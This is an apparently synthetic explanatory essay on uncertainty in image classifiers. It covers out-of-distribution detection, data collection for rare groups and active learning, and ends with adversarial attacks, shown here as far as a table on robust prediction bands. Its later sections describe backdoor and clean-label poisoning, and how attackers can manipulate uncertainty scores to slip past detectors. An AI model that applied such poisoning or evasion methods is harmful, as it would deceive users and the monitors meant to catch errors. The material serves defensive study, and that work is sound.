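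It is hard to tell from output scores whether a network is unsure of the label or the input is outside its training data. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The networks were unsure about ordinary ImageNet images containing several kinds of object, and their scores for these were hard to distinguish from their scores for unfamiliar images.

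Ensembles have a related weakness. As training data accumulate, the members settle on nearly the same function and disagree less, even about images unlike anything in the data. Li and colleagues point out that if disagreement were the right measure of unfamiliarity, no image would be unfamiliar once the training set was large enough. In an experiment with a network's last layer, more data did make a measure of this kind less useful for detecting unfamiliar images. Valentin proposes making ensemble members artificially diverse, which may delay the problem but cannot guarantee that they will disagree about a particular object.

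Density models can miss unfamiliar images, even though they seem better suited to detecting them because they model the images themselves. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to the pictures it had learned from. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, report that a normalizing flow ranked the house numbers as stranger only 2.6% of the time, far worse than guessing.

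They explain it with a formula from earlier work on the problem. Let P be the familiar images, Q the unfamiliar ones and M the model's distribution. The average log density of familiar images minus that of unfamiliar images is

D(Q‖M) − D(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is entropy. A good model makes D(P‖M) small. D(Q‖M) is large if the unfamiliar images differ greatly from the model, which helps detection. But if they are much simpler than the familiar ones, H(Q) − H(P) is strongly negative and can outweigh it.

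Even a perfect model can assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to its training images. Suppose each pixel in the training images varies independently around a mid-grey of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while the unfamiliar images are almost uniformly grey, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average log density per pixel is −½(ln 2π + 1) for the training images and −½(ln 2π + 0.01) for the grey ones, which is 0.495 higher. The training set would still almost never contain a grey image, because there are vastly more noisy images, even though each has a lower density than a typical grey one.

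One response is to reject images whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose testing whether an input's density is typical of the training data. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) instead corrects the density for how simple the image is. Kim and Yoon's method uses a separate, pretrained network to measure how similar an image is to the training images, then adds more noise to less similar images before estimating their density, which raises the entropy of unfamiliar images. The table shows how often, in per cent, each method ranked an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one.

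| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Density alone | Complexity correction | Typicality test | Kim and Yoon | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures; house numbers | 2.6 | 79.4 | 88.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures; celebrity faces | 63.5 | 62.5 | 36.3 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Handwritten digits; clothing | 97.9 | 34.1 | 96.9 | 100 | 100 |

The older corrections fix the problem on one pair of datasets but can make it worse on another. Kim and Yoon's method works on all three pairs, but the pretrained network does about as well alone. Their method still works when they give the density model only the noise, which suggests that the density model contributes little here. The density model did help when they deliberately weakened the similarity measure, raising the score from about 76% to between 78% and 82%.

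The pretrained network's success also partly answers Li and colleagues. Training a network to separate cats from dogs does not push it to learn what an aeroplane looks like, but training it on a thousand classes does. Li and colleagues agree that large-scale pretraining helps, although even the largest network they tested had an error of more than 5% on a harder pair of datasets. They call this error irreducible because a linear classifier trained on examples of both groups could not remove it, but a more flexible classifier might have done better with the same features.

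### The choice of "unseen" data

A detector's score also depends on which images the researchers choose as unfamiliar. House numbers are easier to distinguish from familiar traffic signs than a new warning sign with a red border is. Li and colleagues found that picking the most useful features for one unfamiliar dataset improved the Mahalanobis score by more than ten percentage points on average. But with one network, the features that were best for one dataset made detection worse on two others. Developers don't know in advance what the unfamiliar images will look like, so they can't reliably choose the best features.

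Adding an "unseen" class has the same drawback. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. The network correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in that class, but did poorly on hamsters and mice. Another approach trains the network to be unsure about a large set of odd images. This improved detection on most test sets but reduced accuracy by more than ten per cent on familiar objects under changed conditions. A sign recogniser trained this way might reject more billboards but also misread more snowy signs.

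Some networks trained on both images and text can recognise unfamiliar images using a list of names. Hodge and colleagues cite one that detected more than 90% of the images in a difficult set this way. Someone still has to supply the names, so the method suits American signs better than the blue board. A fairer test would use several unfamiliar datasets, including some that resemble the training data and some that the detector's developers did not choose.

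### What developers can do before release

Restricting the domain, for example to German roads, is the most dependable response to a known gap. Hodge and colleagues report that engineers also narrow the domain when detectors reveal thinly covered parts of it. A narrower domain makes the system less useful, and the restriction works only if the car can detect when it is leaving the domain.

Developers can also search for scenarios that might cause trouble. Valentin suggests withholding random combinations of features from training, then testing the model on them. For the German recogniser, developers might train on snow by day and dry roads by night, then test on snow by night. The class that Farhad and colleagues excluded similarly simulates a new sign.

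Simulation extends the search to combinations too dangerous to stage. Hodge and colleagues also describe image generators that insert unfamiliar objects into pictures to show which ones a detector misses. But a generator learns from existing data, so it may never produce a blue board either, and it can repeat the biases and gaps in that data.

These exercises should lead to measurable requirements for the monitor, such as a maximum rate of false alarms at a given detection rate. The rarity of strange objects also matters. If one sign in 10,000 is strange and a monitor catches 95% of strange signs but falsely flags 5% of ordinary ones, only about one alarm in 500 will be real.

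### Why the first example has to come from the road

Developers cannot deliberately collect data on a scenario that nobody has thought of, because they have to tell the drivers or a search program what to look for. They can ask for images of snow-covered signs, but not of a decorative blue board that has never occurred to them.

The developers can still try to find such a board by driving around. If one appears every million kilometres on average, a test fleet that drives a million kilometres has a 37% chance of encountering none. A hundred thousand customers' cars that each drive 10,000 kilometres a year would together pass about a thousand a year.

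After a car passes a board, someone still has to find it among the recordings. This is hardest for the most dangerous cases, which the recogniser labels with high confidence, as Mishra and colleagues' recogniser labelled the board with 89% confidence. A manufacturer that stores only the images its detector flags will miss whatever the detector misses. It could also store images when the label disagrees with the map or the driver overrules the car, along with a small random sample.

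In the meantime, the car must use a general fallback once the monitor's alarm passes a threshold. Hodge and colleagues recommend that people then examine the stored event, find its cause and decide what to change. They may add the scenario to the training data, but they should also revise the stated domain, the monitor and the assurance argument (the structured case that the system is acceptably safe). If a dirty lens caused the event, retraining the network to treat the image as a new kind of sign would teach it something false.

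After somebody identifies the first blue board, the developers can search old recordings for similar ones, photograph more and add them to the tests. Blue boards are then an under-represented case, and the developers can at least estimate how many more images they need.

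## When does collecting more data help, and when does it not?

Any such estimate starts from how often the recogniser misreads the rare sign, and a small test set leaves that very uncertain. Suppose the recogniser misreads 1 of 10 test images taken at dusk and 100 of 1,000 taken by day. The observed error rate is 10% in both cases. Now suppose the developers considered every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the test, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After k errors in n images, their estimate of the true rate is

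m = (k + 1) / (n + 2), with a standard deviation of √[m(1 − m) / (n + 3)].

| | Dusk | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1 in 10 | 100 in 1,000 |
| Estimated rate | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the true rate is above 20% | 32% | Practically none |

The prior has the same effect as adding one wrong answer and one right answer, which matters with ten images but makes little difference with a thousand.

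Testing the recogniser on more dusk images would give a more precise estimate of its error rate but wouldn't improve it. If the developers found 100 errors in 1,000 dusk images, the recogniser would still misread one dusk sign in ten. Adding dusk images to the training set may reduce the errors, depending on what causes them.

### What more examples can remove

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) studied why models make more errors on some groups of people than on others. They split each group's error into the same three parts as Kläs's model-fit layer: variance, which more examples reduce; bias, which a more flexible model reduces; and noise, their term for the error that no model can remove with the same inputs. They recommend additional measurements to reduce noise.

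They describe a group's error with a learning curve,

error(n) = α · n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training examples from the group and the other letters are constants fitted to test results. The first term shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. The floor, δ, consists of the noise and any bias that would remain with unlimited data.

In one experiment, a model predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed high earners more often among women than among men. This gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. However, the fitted curves implied that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data.

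The floor should be low for a snowy sign that people can read, with most of the error in the first term. The floor is high for digits hidden by water.

### When the input lacks the answer

Additional inputs can lower the floor. Gruber and colleagues show by how much for a predicted quantity Y, an image x and a measurement Z that the system does not yet have:

Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, Z)] + E[(E[Y | x, Z] − E[Y | x])²]

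The first term on the right is the average variance that would remain after measuring Z, and the second is the average reduction. Suppose a smeared sign reads either 30 or 80, and Z is the type of road, taken from a map. Half of these signs are in towns, where they always read 30. The rest are on country roads, where 30 and 80 are equally common. Without the map, the variance is 469. With it, the variance is 0 in towns and 625 on country roads, or about 313 on average. The map reduces the variance on average but raises it on country roads, where the car had been underestimating its uncertainty.

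Collecting a different kind of data can help more than collecting more examples. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) compares models that classify insects into ten groups. A model that used photographs and locations was right 59.0% of the time after 20,000 training examples, while one that used DNA reached 84.5% after 1,000. But the added data has to be relevant to what the model is predicting. In the paper's hospital data, adding microbiological cultures to blood tests raised the share of *E. coli* infections detected from 2% to 40%, but the share of high blood pressure cases detected fell from 30% to 27%, perhaps because the model had more variables to learn from the same patients.

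Some inputs are clear but out of date. *Modeling and Addressing Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Krapf, 2026) lists outdated values, along with noisy and missing ones, as sources of uncertainty. If a speed limit has changed since a car's map was made, the car needs a newer map rather than more photographs.

If the developers can't afford better input, they can change the task. The recogniser could output "speed limit, digits unreadable", or list the possible limits so that the car can keep to the lowest. Conformal prediction produces such lists, using examples held back from training to make them long enough to include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time.

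### Finding groups that an average conceals

Suppose dusk images make up 1% of a test set, and the recogniser misreads 40% of them but only 1% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 98.6%, which does not reveal the problem. Developers therefore group images by records such as the time, weather and country, and test each group separately.

The size of an error gap depends on which groups are compared. In Chen and colleagues' census data, the model missed 41% of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs and 16% of the men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest that finer job categories might improve the predictions for managers, so examining errors within a group can help identify a remedy as well as a problem.

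Often nobody has recorded the attribute that matters, so researchers search for "error slices". *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a set amount and whose members are as alike as possible. The search needs separate validation data because a deep network may fit its training data almost perfectly.

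Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, searched medical images for groups on which a classifier performed poorly. A pretrained network converted each image into features, and a program sorted the images into 15 clusters using these features and the classifier's predictions. For chest X-rays, the program repeatedly found clusters with accuracy below 60%, although most clusters had about 90%. Grouping the same images by recorded attributes, such as age and sex, revealed no groups that weak.

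In a set of skin images, the classifier was right on only 5% of one cluster. The cluster had 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the classifier must have called nearly all the benign ones malignant. Because the clustering used the classifier's predictions, this cluster may partly reflect those errors rather than a distinct kind of lesion. Still, the skin clusters largely matched visible traits such as colour and size. The chest clusters did not match the recorded patient attributes, so someone would have to examine the images before deciding what to collect.

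### Collecting more of one group

Collecting more data from a group on which a model performs poorly does not always improve its accuracy on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained pretrained models further on datasets of constant size, varying one group's share from 0 to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not these datasets included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any of them. Neither a group's scarcity in the original training data nor the model's poor accuracy on it reliably predicted whether a larger share would help.

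Alloula and colleagues' explanation is that a group's share matters if the pretrained network represents that group differently from the others. For example, a network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones could handle digits in a new colour, but not digits it had never seen. They also prove that when only the network's last layer changes, changing two groups' shares can change either group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. Here ε is the total variation distance between the two groups' feature distributions within each class, meaning the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any event.

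In tests on two large radiology models, balancing the training data by camera view or imaging procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect, as expected from the distances between groups. Developers of the sign recogniser could likewise measure the distance between snowy and clear signs before sending out photographers. However, estimates of the distance tend to be too high for small groups, so they are least reliable for the rare signs the developers are concerned about.

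The source of the new data matters too. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive care patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added hospital.

| Patients | Best | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
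| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |

Tan and colleagues tested three sensible rules for choosing a hospital to collect more data from: pick the one with the most patients from the target group, the one with the highest share of them, or the one whose patients were most similar. None of the rules reliably predicted how much the added data would help.

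Some of this variation is probably due to chance. Each test used 400 patients, and at one hospital only 5% of patients were "Other". That is about 20 people per test, so a single patient could change the measured accuracy for that group by five points. Repeating the tests on different splits of the data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The best predictor of a change in accuracy was the change in "mean discrepancy", the difference between the share of positive predictions in a group and the actual share of positive cases. But developers can only calculate this change after training a model with the new data and testing it on labelled patients from the group, so it helps explain why adding data failed but doesn't help them decide which hospital to approach first.

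### Letting the model choose what to label

Customers' cars record far more images than people can label. Active learning, which often picks the images on which the model is least certain, can save a lot of labeling. *HeAL3D* (Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp, 2025) matched the accuracy of training on a full driving dataset by using 24% of its samples.

Active learning reduces labelling most when the important cases are rare. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) compared methods for finding defects. When 5% of the items were defective, two active learning methods found about three quarters of the defects after people had labelled 20% of the pool, whereas random selection would find about a fifth. They also nearly tripled the F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct. When 95% or more of the items were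 defective, the gain was negligible.

Random selection can still be hard to beat. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) notes that active learning may do no better than random selection, or even worse, if it starts with few labels, selects large batches or faces a distribution shift. *nnActive* (2025) tested active learning methods for marking structures in three-dimensional medical scans. All beat plain random selection, but they often did worse than random selection that favoured the structures of interest over the background. For the sign recogniser, labelling a random sample of dusk images might work about as well as choosing images with a sophisticated uncertainty score.

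Active learning can also fail to find the group that needs more data. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) trained text classifiers to find a class that made up about 1% of the documents. The study left known subgroups of this class out of the initial labelled set and tested whether eight strategies would recover them. Almost every strategy did so on news articles, but on hate speech, strategies based on uncertainty recovered less of the missing subgroups than random selection did.

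A likely reason is that a model can be confidently wrong about a subgroup it has never seen, so a method that selects examples the model is uncertain about will pass over that subgroup. Epistemic uncertainty scores are also only a rough guide to how much new labels will add. Discriminative active learning, which looks for documents unlike those already labelled, recovered 55% of the missing subgroups with no significant loss in F1 score. Overall scores did not show these differences, so developers who use active learning still need to test the model on each subgroup.

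### Reweighting and synthetic data

Reweighting multiplies the effect of rare examples during training. If ten dusk images each have a weight of 100, they count as much as 1,000 ordinary images, but they still show only ten scenes. Oversampling, which repeats the images, has the same drawback. Tan and colleagues note that it adds no information and that the model may fit the repeated examples too closely.

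Balancing has had mixed results. Alloula and colleagues cite studies in which it greatly improved accuracy on the weakest group. In others, accuracy on medical images of women stayed level or fell as women's share of the training set rose. Some methods instead give more weight to whichever groups have the highest loss. This is risky when the cause of the high loss is unknown, because unreadable wet-lens images would have a high loss throughout training and could take weight away from the snowy signs, which would benefit from it.

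Synthetic data can add some variety. Tan and colleagues cite evidence that generative models work better than oversampling for data with many variables, such as images. Developers could also add artificial snow to clear photographs of every sign to supply combinations missing from the training set. But real snow may stick to signs in patterns that the software does not reproduce, and the network may learn to recognise the artificial snow instead. The test set should therefore contain real photographs of snowy signs, even if most of the training images are synthetic.

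### An early test of choosing a remedy from the scores

In *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021) tried to automate the choice between collecting data and other remedies. Their Risk Advisor is a meta-learner, a second model that predicts when a trained classifier will be wrong. It needs only the classifier's training data and predictions. Its ten models, built from decision trees, learn from whether the classifier got each training example right.

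It produces three scores, each linked to a remedy:

- **Model uncertainty** is the average predicted probability of an error. A high value suggests a more flexible classifier.
- **Aleatoric uncertainty** is the average entropy of the ten predictions. A high value suggests letting the system decline to answer, although this may fall hardest on rare groups.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** is the disagreement among the ten, calculated with the entropy split. A high value suggests collecting more data.

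The entropies describe doubt about whether the classifier is wrong, not about which label is right. Applied to the dusk and day images, with the uniform prior in place of the ten models, the definitions give these values:

| | Model | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk, 1 error in 10 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.055 |
| Day, 100 errors in 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.001 |

The epistemic score is correctly much higher for dusk than for day, but in both rows it is much lower than the aleatoric score. It is therefore better for comparing groups than for deciding which cause of uncertainty dominates within a group.

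Lahoti and colleagues first used artificial data, with one test for each cause of uncertainty. They fitted a straight boundary to two concentric circles, tested a network on points far from its training data, and added noise to two overlapping classes. In each test, the score for that cause was high where the errors occurred. However, they judged this from plots, and in these tests they did not measure whether each score stayed low for the other two causes.

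They then used nine real datasets and six types of classifier. The sum of the three scores usually predicted errors better than the classifier's own confidence did. The epistemic score was less consistent at detecting unfamiliar cases. When classifiers trained on white wine data were given red wine data, the score ranked an unfamiliar case above a familiar one 81% to 91% of the time. For classifiers trained on census data from men only and tested on both sexes, the figure was 48% to 57%, close to guessing.

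The retraining test used epistemic scores to choose additional examples from a labelled pool for a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. On heart disease data from new countries, accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% after 20% of the pool was added. With the other selection methods, accuracy stayed near 70% even after 40% was added. On red wine data, accuracy rose by 10 points with 10% of the pool, and gains on the other two datasets were smaller.

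These results support using the epistemic score to select data, at least for a simple classifier and a pool that already contains the missing cases. They don't show that the three scores together identify the best remedy, because on real data Lahoti and colleagues had no independent record of which errors came from noise or from a limited model. The method may also work poorly with large networks, because a network that fits its training data almost perfectly gives the meta-learner few errors to learn from.

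Hoarau and colleagues later built a system that chooses between two remedies. It accepts an answer if the conformal list contains only one class. Otherwise, it requests another kind of input if aleatoric uncertainty is higher than epistemic uncertainty, and more labelled examples if not. As the training set grew, the system rejected fewer answers for epistemic reasons, as it should. But they trained the models on randomly chosen examples, so the accuracy figures measure the value of more labels and inputs, not how well the rule chose between them. The rule also assumes that the two uncertainty scores are on the same scale. A system using a similar comparison would request a new sensor for the dusk images after only ten examples.

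### A trial before a large order

A more direct method is to add some data and measure the effect. For dusk images, the developers could proceed as follows:

1. Show stored images to several people. If they cannot read the signs, look for a better input.
2. Set aside several hundred dusk images for testing.
3. Train the recogniser with 100, 400 and 1,600 other dusk images, several times each, and keep everything else the same.
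4. As a control, add the same numbers of ordinary images instead.
5. Compare the errors at dusk, and check that other groups have not become worse.

Suppose the error rate at dusk is 20% with 100 images, 14% with 400 and 11% with 1,600. The curve 1.2 · n^(−½) + 0.08, where n is the number of images, fits these figures. It predicts that another 4,800 images would lower the error rate by only 1.5 percentage points, to 9.5%, and that no number of images would bring it below 8%. If ordinary images reduce the error just as much, there is no need to send photographers out at dusk.

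A flat curve does not prove that the images lack information, because the floor also includes bias. For example, a recogniser that shrinks every image before reading it may lose digits that people can see in the original. More dusk images would not help, and the developers might wrongly blame the camera. They should also train a more flexible network on the same images. Chen and colleagues point out that noise is the same for both models, so comparing their errors cancels it out. If the more flexible network also fails on signs that people can read, wrong labels are another possible cause.

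Estimating the noise directly is much less reliable. On the census data, Chen and colleagues estimated the noise for men at between 0.1% and 4% with one method and between 10% and 19% with another.

A trial can also mislead if the test set is too small. If the true error rate is 10%, the model will make no errors on ten test images 35% of the time, so a useless addition could appear to have fixed the problem. New images from a different camera or country may raise the error, as data from some of the added hospitals did, even though images from the original source would have lowered it. And if half the dusk errors come from readable snowy signs and half from wet lenses, the combined curve will level off while the model is still improving on the snowy signs. The developers should plot readable and unreadable images separately before they stop collecting.

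## Is deliberate manipulation a kind of uncertainty, and what does it call for?

A trial like this works because next winter's dusk will look much like last winter's, but a person putting stickers on a stop sign can search for an arrangement that the trial did not include. It is therefore debatable whether manipulation should be listed as a cause of uncertainty.

### Two ways to count a sticker

On one view, deliberate manipulation is a kind of uncertainty, because stickers on a stop sign make an image recogniser's outputs wrong just as snow does. Suppose one stop sign in 100,000 carries stickers meant to fool the recogniser, and it misreads half of those signs. Attacks then cause one error per 200,000 stop signs, which the developers can compare with the error rate due to snow. Some organisations have records they can use to estimate such rates. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, the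 US standards agency, 2025) reports that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020.

The other view treats manipulation as a security threat, which the probabilities of natural events cannot describe. An opponent will pick the signs that a recogniser reads badly, whereas snow is no more likely to fall on those signs than on others. The opponent also reacts to the defence, as *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes in the case of spam. Once filters could recognise the wording of spam, senders put the text inside images. The filters' makers then extracted text from images, and the senders added visual noise to make it unreadable to software. A filter's error rate on one year's spam was a poor guide to its error rate on the next year's, partly because the filter's success led senders to change their methods.

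Biggio and Roli borrow a distinction from the former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld. They argue that machine learning can deal with "known unknowns", where all the possible answers are listed and only the right one is in doubt. Attackers often produce "unknown unknowns", inputs so different from the training data that nobody planned for them, which a model may misclassify with high confidence. Developers can simulate attacks before release, but only the ones they have thought of. Stickers on stop signs are no longer unknown unknowns because researchers demonstrated them years ago, so developers know that someone may use stickers but not which ones.

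The two views are compatible if developers use them for different purposes. Attacks belong in any account of how the recogniser may go wrong, but how often they have happened is a poor guide to how strong the defence should be. Attacks can also cause many errors at once, because stickers that fool one car may fool every car with the same software. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of cars that all choose unsafe actions because of the same fault.

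### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training data

NIST classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. Apart from attacks that steal information, the main types are evasion, which changes inputs during use, and poisoning, which corrupts training.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inputs during use | The model misreads the altered inputs |
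| Availability poisoning | Part of the training data | The model gets worse at everything |
| Targeted poisoning | Part of the training data | The model misreads a few chosen inputs |
| Backdoor poisoning | Part of the training data, and inputs during use | The model misreads inputs that contain a chosen pattern |
| Model poisoning | The model's parameters, for example through a supplier | Any of the poisoning effects above |

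The stickers in the running example are a case of evasion. Evasion and backdoors need separate defences, such as hardening the recogniser against the stickers and cleaning the training set to guard against a backdoor.

Ordinary tests usually reveal availability poisoning because it lowers overall accuracy. A backdoor is harder to find. None of the benchmark's test images contains the chosen pattern, so the recogniser may still read 99% of them correctly. Rechecking the labels may not help either, because in the "clean-label" attacks NIST describes, the attacker influences the training images but not their labels.

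### Average error and worst-case error

Suppose a sticker can go in any of 100 positions on a stop sign. On each sign, exactly one position makes the recogniser misread it, and that position differs from sign to sign. If stickers were placed at random, the recogniser would misread 1% of the signs. An opponent who can find that position on each sign can make the recogniser misread all of them.

In symbols, let f(x) be the label for image x, y the correct label and Δ the set of allowed changes. Then

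average error = P(f(x + δ) ≠ y), with δ drawn at random from Δ,

worst-case error = P(f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ in Δ).

Training can aim at either. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss L on the training images:

min_θ E[L(f_θ(x), y)]

Adversarial training, the most common way of hardening a model, replaces each image's loss with the highest loss that any allowed change could cause:

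min_θ E[max_{δ∈Δ} L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

The inner step searches for the most damaging change to each image, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the damage. The E outside the brackets still averages over images, so training protects the model against the worst change to a typical sign but can still leave it unreliable on a rare one.

A program cannot try every allowed change, so it only approximates the inner maximum. Tests have the same limitation. A recogniser that withstands every known attack may still have a high worst-case error, because an undiscovered attack could succeed. NIST cites one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs and another that bypassed 13 published defences. NIST recommends testing a defence against attacks designed to defeat it.

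### What a certified radius guarantees

Some methods replace the search for attacks with a mathematical guarantee. One of them, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. Suppose the noise in each pixel value has a standard deviation of σ, and the winning label has a probability p of more than one half. No change smaller than

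R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the smoothed classifier's label. R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, such as 2.33 for 99%. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Because the program estimates p from a sample, the guarantee itself holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

For example, with pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius is 1.16. A colour image of 48 by 48 pixels has 6,912 values, so an opponent could shift every one of them by almost 0.014 without changing the label. A sticker that changes every value in a 10 by 10 pixel area by 0.5 produces a total change of size 8.7, far outside the radius.

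The guarantee therefore covers faint changes spread over the whole image much better than it covers stickers. *Science of Safe AI* criticises many robustness methods for this limitation, because changes in practice come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. Developers can certify a model against other sets of changes, but they must define each set in advance.

A certified label can also be wrong, because the radius shows only that the label is stable. If stickers have already pushed a stop sign well into the region that the recogniser labels "speed limit 80", the false label can have a large radius. A poisoned recogniser can give large radii to the labels its attacker wanted.

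Smoothing certifies only some images and lowers accuracy. Formal verification proves properties of a network without random sampling, but it requires so much computation that NIST lists scale as one of its main limits.

### Why a low uncertainty score is no proof

The recogniser calculates its uncertainty score from the same image that the opponent may have altered, so an opponent who can influence the label can often influence the score too. Biggio and Roli think it more realistic to assume that attackers aim for high confidence in the wrong answer than for the smallest possible change to the image. Detectors built to spot naturally occurring unfamiliar inputs have the same weakness if they rely on that image. An opponent can also keep the uncertainty score low by poisoning the training data.

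Attackers may also want to raise a model's uncertainty. If a hospital sends uncertain cases for more tests, an attacker can overload the hospital by making every case look uncertain. A high uncertainty score therefore doesn't prove that the uncertainty arose without manipulation.

NIST describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers examined 4,600 of these cases and identified 100 deliberate attempts at evasion, most of which used simple edits. Pages that fooled the detector and left it confident would not have been in this sample, so the evidence is biased toward attempts that left it uncertain.

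### The Cagliari study

If adversarial training makes labels harder to manipulate, it might do the same for uncertainty scores. In *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2025) tested this on 23 published models that had undergone adversarial training, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet.

For each of 8,000 test images per dataset, researchers looked for the small changes that most raised the entropy of the model's prediction and those that most lowered it. The changes could shift each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The gap between the highest and lowest entropy they found is the image's "uncertainty span". A narrow span means that an attacker has little influence over the entropy.

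| | CIFAR-10 (14 models) | ImageNet (8 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on untouched images | 80–94% | 53–79% |
| Accuracy under attack | 49–71% | 25–60% |
| Average span, as a share of the maximum entropy | 15–40% | 20–33% |

The table omits one CIFAR-10 model, which had the narrowest span of all. The researchers marked its result as unreliable because the model's design can hide weaknesses from the kind of attack they used.

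These spans are hard to interpret because the experiment included no ordinary models for comparison. The researchers did make one such comparison for models that label every pixel of a photograph. The average span was 87% of the maximum for an ordinary model and 8% for an adversarially trained one, but the two models also had different architectures.

Ledda and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the case of two classes. Suppose a fraction z of identical-looking images belong to class A, and an opponent can shift the model's probability by up to β. If the model gives A a probability of α, its worst-case loss is

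−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β),

which is lowest at α = z − β(2z − 1). For z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the model should answer 74%, although 90% is the true figure. Adversarial training thus makes a model underconfident. An opponent who wants to create false confidence then has to start from a lower score.

The experiments confirmed the underconfidence. On untouched images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and seven of the eight ImageNet models were less confident than they should have been. Even after changes to the images meant to inflate confidence, only five of the CIFAR-10 models and four of the ImageNet models were overconfident on average.

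This makes the scores harder to manipulate, but not necessarily more trustworthy. The CIFAR-10 model with the narrowest reliable span classified 86% of untouched images correctly, but its average confidence was about 47%. A model that gave every image the same score would have a span of zero but be useless. Developers could recalibrate an underconfident model, but that might widen its span again. The study did not test recalibration.

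The researchers also mixed in unfamiliar images and altered them to make the models confident. Before the changes, six CIFAR-10 models ranked images of new but similar classes as more uncertain than familiar ones 82% to 84% of the time. Afterwards, the figure fell to between 64% and 68% for five models and to 35%, worse than guessing, for the sixth. When the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, the figure fell by only 3 to 9 points. According to the team's earlier work, ordinary models can fail completely in such a test, so adversarial training does help. But a monitor that relied on these scores would still miss many altered images.

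The sixth model also shows that robust labels do not ensure robust scores. Its accuracy under attack was 64%, about average for the group, but its span was the widest. The study measured only the entropy of single networks, so it did not test whether an attacker can also manipulate the disagreement within an ensemble.

### Bounding the risk without extra test data

A span describes how far an opponent can move a score, and a radius describes the neighbourhood of one image. Developers also need to know how often a worst-case error is possible across all inputs. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on this frequency from the training data alone.

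The main example is a model that predicts a quantity as a band, a central value plus or minus a fixed margin. The ordinary risk is the probability that a new case falls outside the band. The adversarial risk is the probability that at least one allowed change would put it outside. To bound the adversarial risk, the developers count the training cases that some allowed change would push out of the band, together with those that lie exactly on its edge after any altered copies used in training have been added. Leaving out the edge cases would make the risk look too low, because the band was fitted to them. If the count is k out of N cases, the risk is close to k/N, with an uncertainty that shrinks as N grows. The cases must be independent and come from the same source as later ones, but the developers do not need to know their distribution.

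The researchers tested the method on NASA flights of a small remotely piloted aircraft that repeatedly stalled. The model predicted lift from the aircraft's angle to the airflow. They trained an ordinary version on 1,350 measurements from 12 flights, and a robust version on those measurements plus altered copies of each. The allowed changes covered typical differences between flights.

| | Ordinary | Robust |
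|---|---|---|
| Margin on each side | 0.127 | 0.150 |
| Upper bound on ordinary risk | 3.2% | 2.9% |
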